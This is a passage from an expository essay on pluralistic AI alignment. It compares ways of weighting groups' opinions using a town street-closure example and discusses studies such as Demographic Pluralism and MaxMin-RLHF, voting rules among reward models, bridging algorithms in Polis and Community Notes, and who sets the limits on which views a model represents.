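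Under this arrangement, nobody gets a particular answer because of their age, and outsiders can still test whether the system works worse for older people. It also fits the evidence that people's answers usually predict their other answers better than demographic attributes do. The test is useful even if the developer treats all groups alike, because *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found that the same amount of training improved the model's match with some groups much more than with others.

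In practice, the two jobs are hard to keep apart. Sorensen and colleagues found that predictions were generally best when a model had both a value profile and a list of attributes, so developers have a reason to use attributes for prediction as well. A reasonable compromise is to treat an attribute as a first guess that the user can see and correct, and that counts for less with every answer the user gives. (Auditing still requires demographic data, and inferring people's beliefs still requires their consent.)

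The audit also covers only the groups on its list, and finding a gap doesn't settle how much accuracy for the majority a developer should give up to close it. For public answers, the mixed proposal shows which groups' views the model portrays inaccurately, but not how much anyone's view should count.

### How weights change the result

Suppose a town has three groups, with 60%, 30% and 10% of its residents. Support for the street closure is 20% in the largest group, 70% in the middle one and 90% in the smallest. If each group counts in proportion to its size, overall support is

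0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42

If each group counts equally, it is

(0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.60

The choice of weights decides whether the closure appears to have majority support. If every group gets equal weight, the way an analyst divides people into groups also decides this. The table assumes that when a group is split, both halves have the same views.

| How the analyst divides the residents | Population weights | Equal weights |
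| --- | --- | --- |
| Three groups | 42% | 60% |
| Smallest group split in two | 42% | 67.5% |
| Largest group split in two | 42% | 50% |
| Middle and smallest groups merged | 42% | 47.5% |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. A figure that gives each group equal weight is therefore not an estimate of public opinion, and someone who wants a particular result can get closer to it by redrawing the groups.

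Equal weights make more sense when a model presents arguments instead of a percentage. Wu and Bodhwani note that a tool for deliberation may intentionally give neglected perspectives more prominence. If each group gets a paragraph, readers will see even the smallest group's arguments. But each group needs a reason to be included that doesn't depend on the result, such as a history of exclusion from public decisions.

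Under population weights, splitting a group doesn't increase its total weight, but someone has to decide who belongs to the population. Commuters who drive down the street don't live in the town, and counting them could change the 42% considerably. A permanent minority can also lose on every question under population weights.

### When equal weights predict better

If population weights are right for estimating public opinion, it is surprising that equal weights have done better in practice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimated how people in 131 countries answered survey questions without training on any survey answers. For each question, their method works as follows:

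1. A language model picks the relevant attributes, such as religion for a question about abortion. Age and gender are always included.
2. The method lists every combination of those attributes and estimates its size by multiplying the shares. If half the population are women and 20% are Catholic, it assumes that 10% are Catholic women. A model then removes combinations it finds implausible.
3. A model writes several different perspectives for each remaining group.
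4. A model predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective. The method averages these within each group, and then across groups.

For the last step, Wu and colleagues compared population weights, equal weights and inverse weights, which give the smallest groups the most influence. In the town, inverse weights would put support for the closure at 69%. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real national answers. Like total variation, this distance is zero for a perfect match.

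| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights came closest with all four models, though never by more than 0.008. The researchers attribute this to population weights giving more influence to larger groups, for which the predictions tended to be worse.

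The same thing can happen in the town. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that nobody in the largest group supports the closure but gets the other two groups right. Population weights then give 30%, which is 12 points below the true figure, and equal weights give 53%, which is about 11 points above it. Equal weights come closer here because the wrong prediction partly offsets the error from weighting the groups equally. If the predictions for every group were accurate, equal weights would be 18 points off and population weights would give the true figure.

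Wu and colleagues write that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule. Their result concerns how to correct a model's errors, so it is not evidence that small groups deserve more influence.

Weighting also mattered much less than representing disagreement within groups. In a separate check with Qwen2.5-7B, writing only one perspective per group raised the distance from national answers from 0.21 to 0.31. The step that removes implausible combinations may matter too. Wu and colleagues warn that it can exclude real minorities, and a group the model has removed has no influence under any weighting rule.

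### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to choose the answer that suits the worst-served group as well as possible. In the town, that answer is 55%. It is halfway between 20% and 90%, so its largest distance from any group is as small as it can be.

| Rule | Figure | Distance from the 60% group | From the 30% group | From the 10% group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population weights | 42% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
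| Equal weights | 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Worst group | 55% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

This figure changes if an analyst splits off people with more extreme views, but not if the analyst splits a group into halves that agree. If everyone in one half of the smallest group supports the closure, listing that half separately raises the figure to 60%, halfway between 20% and 100%. Listing a single supporter as a group would have the same effect.

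Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this idea into a training method. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The groups are therefore opinion clusters. The method then trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The goal is

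maximise over models: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

To show why this might be necessary, the researchers trained a single reward model on the choices of two simulated groups. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than a coin toss. The paper's overall accuracy falls from 69% to 57%, but that average gives both groups equal weight. Weighted by the number of people, accuracy would be 69% in both cases, which would hide the drop for the minority.

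The method then did better for both groups. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with it beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 60% of those judged by the minority's. Training with a single reward model on the ten-to-one mix gave 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the people and judged the results, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how well it would serve real minorities.

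An earlier experiment in the paper also shows that the method is most likely to succeed when people's preferences are compatible. The majority wanted positive film reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review could satisfy everyone. No answer can do that when people disagree about whether to close the street.

Rewards are hard to compare between groups because a reward model learns from choices, and its predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction the same but makes the group look better off, so a method that helps the worst-off group may stop helping it. Choices alone can't show which group is worst off, so someone has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training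 unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

### Letting individuals vote

Counting individuals instead of groups avoids having to define the groups. Freedman proposes a jury of reward models, each representing one person. Like PAL, her method describes each person by their weights on a few shared components, in this case reward functions. She cites research in which ten choices were enough to estimate a new person's weights. For each question, a language model writes several candidate answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

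The voting rule matters because language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors want the street closed and 40 want it open, but the candidates include two nearly identical answers for closing it. They get 31 and 29 first-place votes, so the answer against closing it wins with 40. Freedman therefore uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice. The 29 votes go to the other answer for closing the street, which wins 60–40.

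Training on pooled preferences also involves a voting rule, although developers don't usually choose it deliberately. Freedman cites a proof that standard training on human feedback follows the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every alternative a person ranks below it. She favours an explicit rule because people can inspect and debate it. In her own test, which used simulated jurors with the moral outlooks of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both the choice of jurors and the choice of rule could substantially change the outcome.

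### Looking for agreement between opinion clusters

*Bridging* rules select answers that people on different sides support, regardless of the total number of supporters. Two working systems use such rules, and both identify the sides by comparing people's votes.

Polis is an online tool for public consultations in which participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. Because they can add statements at any time, most people never vote on most statements. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Polis uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main directions in which people's votes differ, and then sorts the participants into clusters. It can score each statement by multiplying together its levels of support in the clusters.

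| Statement | Support in cluster A | Support in cluster B | Average | Product | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the street completely | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Close it at weekends | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |

In this invented example, the two statements have the same average, but closing the street at weekends has a clearly higher product. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the lower of the two figures instead, which gives the same ranking here. Under both scores, a small cluster can block a statement that a large one strongly supports. Splitting a cluster in two also gives it more influence on the product, because its support is then multiplied in twice. The split doesn't change the lower figure if the two halves agree.

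*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested whether bridging favours vague statements that mean something different to each side. In four Polis datasets, it found no stable tendency for ambiguous statements to get more support across clusters.

Community Notes adds fact-checking notes to posts on the social network X. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that a note appears publicly only if it gets support across political lines. The system predicts how helpful rater u will find note n with the same kind of factorisation that Li and colleagues used for survey answers:

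predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's position fᵤ and the note's position fₙ lie on a single scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings, so their product is large when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core version of the algorithm counts a note as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40, as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower, and as needing more ratings if it falls in between.

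The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as strong for the i terms as for the f terms, so the algorithm attributes a rating to a shared viewpoint whenever it can. To see the effect, suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and they sit at either +1 or −1 on the scale. If the values have to reproduce the ratings exactly, we get:

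| Ratings | Note's position (fₙ) | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0 | 0.70 | Shown |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.50 | 0.20 | Needs more ratings |
| One side says "helpful", the other hasn't voted | 0.58 | 0.12 | Needs more ratings |

Every rating in the last row is positive, but the note still fails because a shared viewpoint could explain all the ratings. More supporters from the same side would hardly help.

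The single scale is a weakness because a note can pass when left and right agree about it, even if religious and secular raters don't. Agreement can also be temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studied notes that disappeared after X had displayed them. When the researchers reran the algorithm without certain groups of raters, the scores of these notes rose substantially, which suggests that negative ratings from a small group with different views had lowered them. Those raters may have caught bad notes or voted for their side.

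Bridging suits the third use, a single public answer, better than the other two. It would badly misstate public opinion because, by design, it leaves out whatever divides people. It might show the council that residents would accept a weekend closure, but if the clusters agree on nothing, it gives the council no answer.

### Who gets to decide

Every rule so far involves choices that the data don't determine. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. This shifts attention from which principles are true to how they are chosen, and the procedure for choosing them can also be unfair. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of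 raters is aligned with that procedure, but not necessarily with justice.

The choice of raters affects which model is chosen. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of participants from the PRISM data, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger groups tended to choose models that suited the population better. The model chosen by a group of men suited the US sample as a whole less well than the one chosen by a representative group of the same size. Judged by the average over everyone, 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better than 100 representative ones, but they chose worse for people who weren't white.

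The participants also disagreed about whether models should reflect people's values at all. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and the ratings varied widely. A fair procedure should therefore include the option that a model keeps out of some questions. (The participants were English-speaking online workers, so these figures don't represent the world's population.)

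In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and outside researchers, about a thousand US adults, chosen to be representative, used Polis to help write a model's principles. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the model trained on these principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as maths. This is encouraging evidence that public input needn't make a model worse. It doesn't show that the principles were legitimate, because a lower bias score doesn't measure whether the participants would recognise their views in the model's answers, and people outside the United States had no say.

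Developers mostly write the rules for contested questions themselves. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, instructed models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant perspectives fairly. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls for balanced information on political questions and for Claude to be as reticent about its personal opinions as professionals usually are with the public. Both defaults resemble Overton pluralism and leave the company to judge which perspectives are significant. Publishing them still helps, because outsiders can check whether a model meant to be even-handed always takes the same side.

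*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues for many sources of authority over AI instead of one model that combines everyone's views. A school, a church and a newspaper could then each set rules for the models they use. This lowers the stakes of any single decision, and people who dislike one set of rules can go elsewhere. But someone still has to choose the defaults for a general-purpose chatbot, and residents who dislike their council's rules can't switch to another council.

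### Views that need more than supporters

People sometimes hold views that a model shouldn't express on their behalf. *Position* (2026) argues for a floor, a set of properties that a system must never violate, with plenty of room for disagreement above it. It also warns that a fair negotiation won't necessarily produce such a floor, because if the parties hold values that violate it, the negotiation may endorse those values.

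Suppose 20% of a town's residents think landlords should be free to turn away tenants of a certain ethnicity. A model that estimates public opinion should report the 20%, because hiding it would mislead anyone trying to understand the town. A model that helps a landlord shouldn't write an advertisement excluding those tenants, even if the landlord sincerely wants it, because it would harm the people excluded. And a model that drafts the town's housing policy shouldn't give the view 20% of the weight in deciding what the policy says.

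False factual beliefs need similar treatment. If 30% of people believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a pollster should report that figure, but a doctor's assistant shouldn't give the belief 30% of its answer. It can still address people's reasons for believing it, such as distrust of the company that makes the vaccine.

The floor has to be set before the weights. A worst-group rule gives the most influence to whichever group is furthest from the current answer, so without a floor it would pull a housing policy toward people who want to exclude their neighbours. If those people formed their own opinion cluster, bridging would let them block a statement that everyone else supports.

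Whoever sets the minimum standard for which views a model represents may exclude views because they dislike them. Wanting less immigration, for example, is an ordinary political position, and a standard that excluded it would leave out the views of a large part of the population in most countries. It is safer to exclude only views that would harm particular people or that the evidence clearly contradicts, to publish the reason for each exclusion, and to let people appeal.
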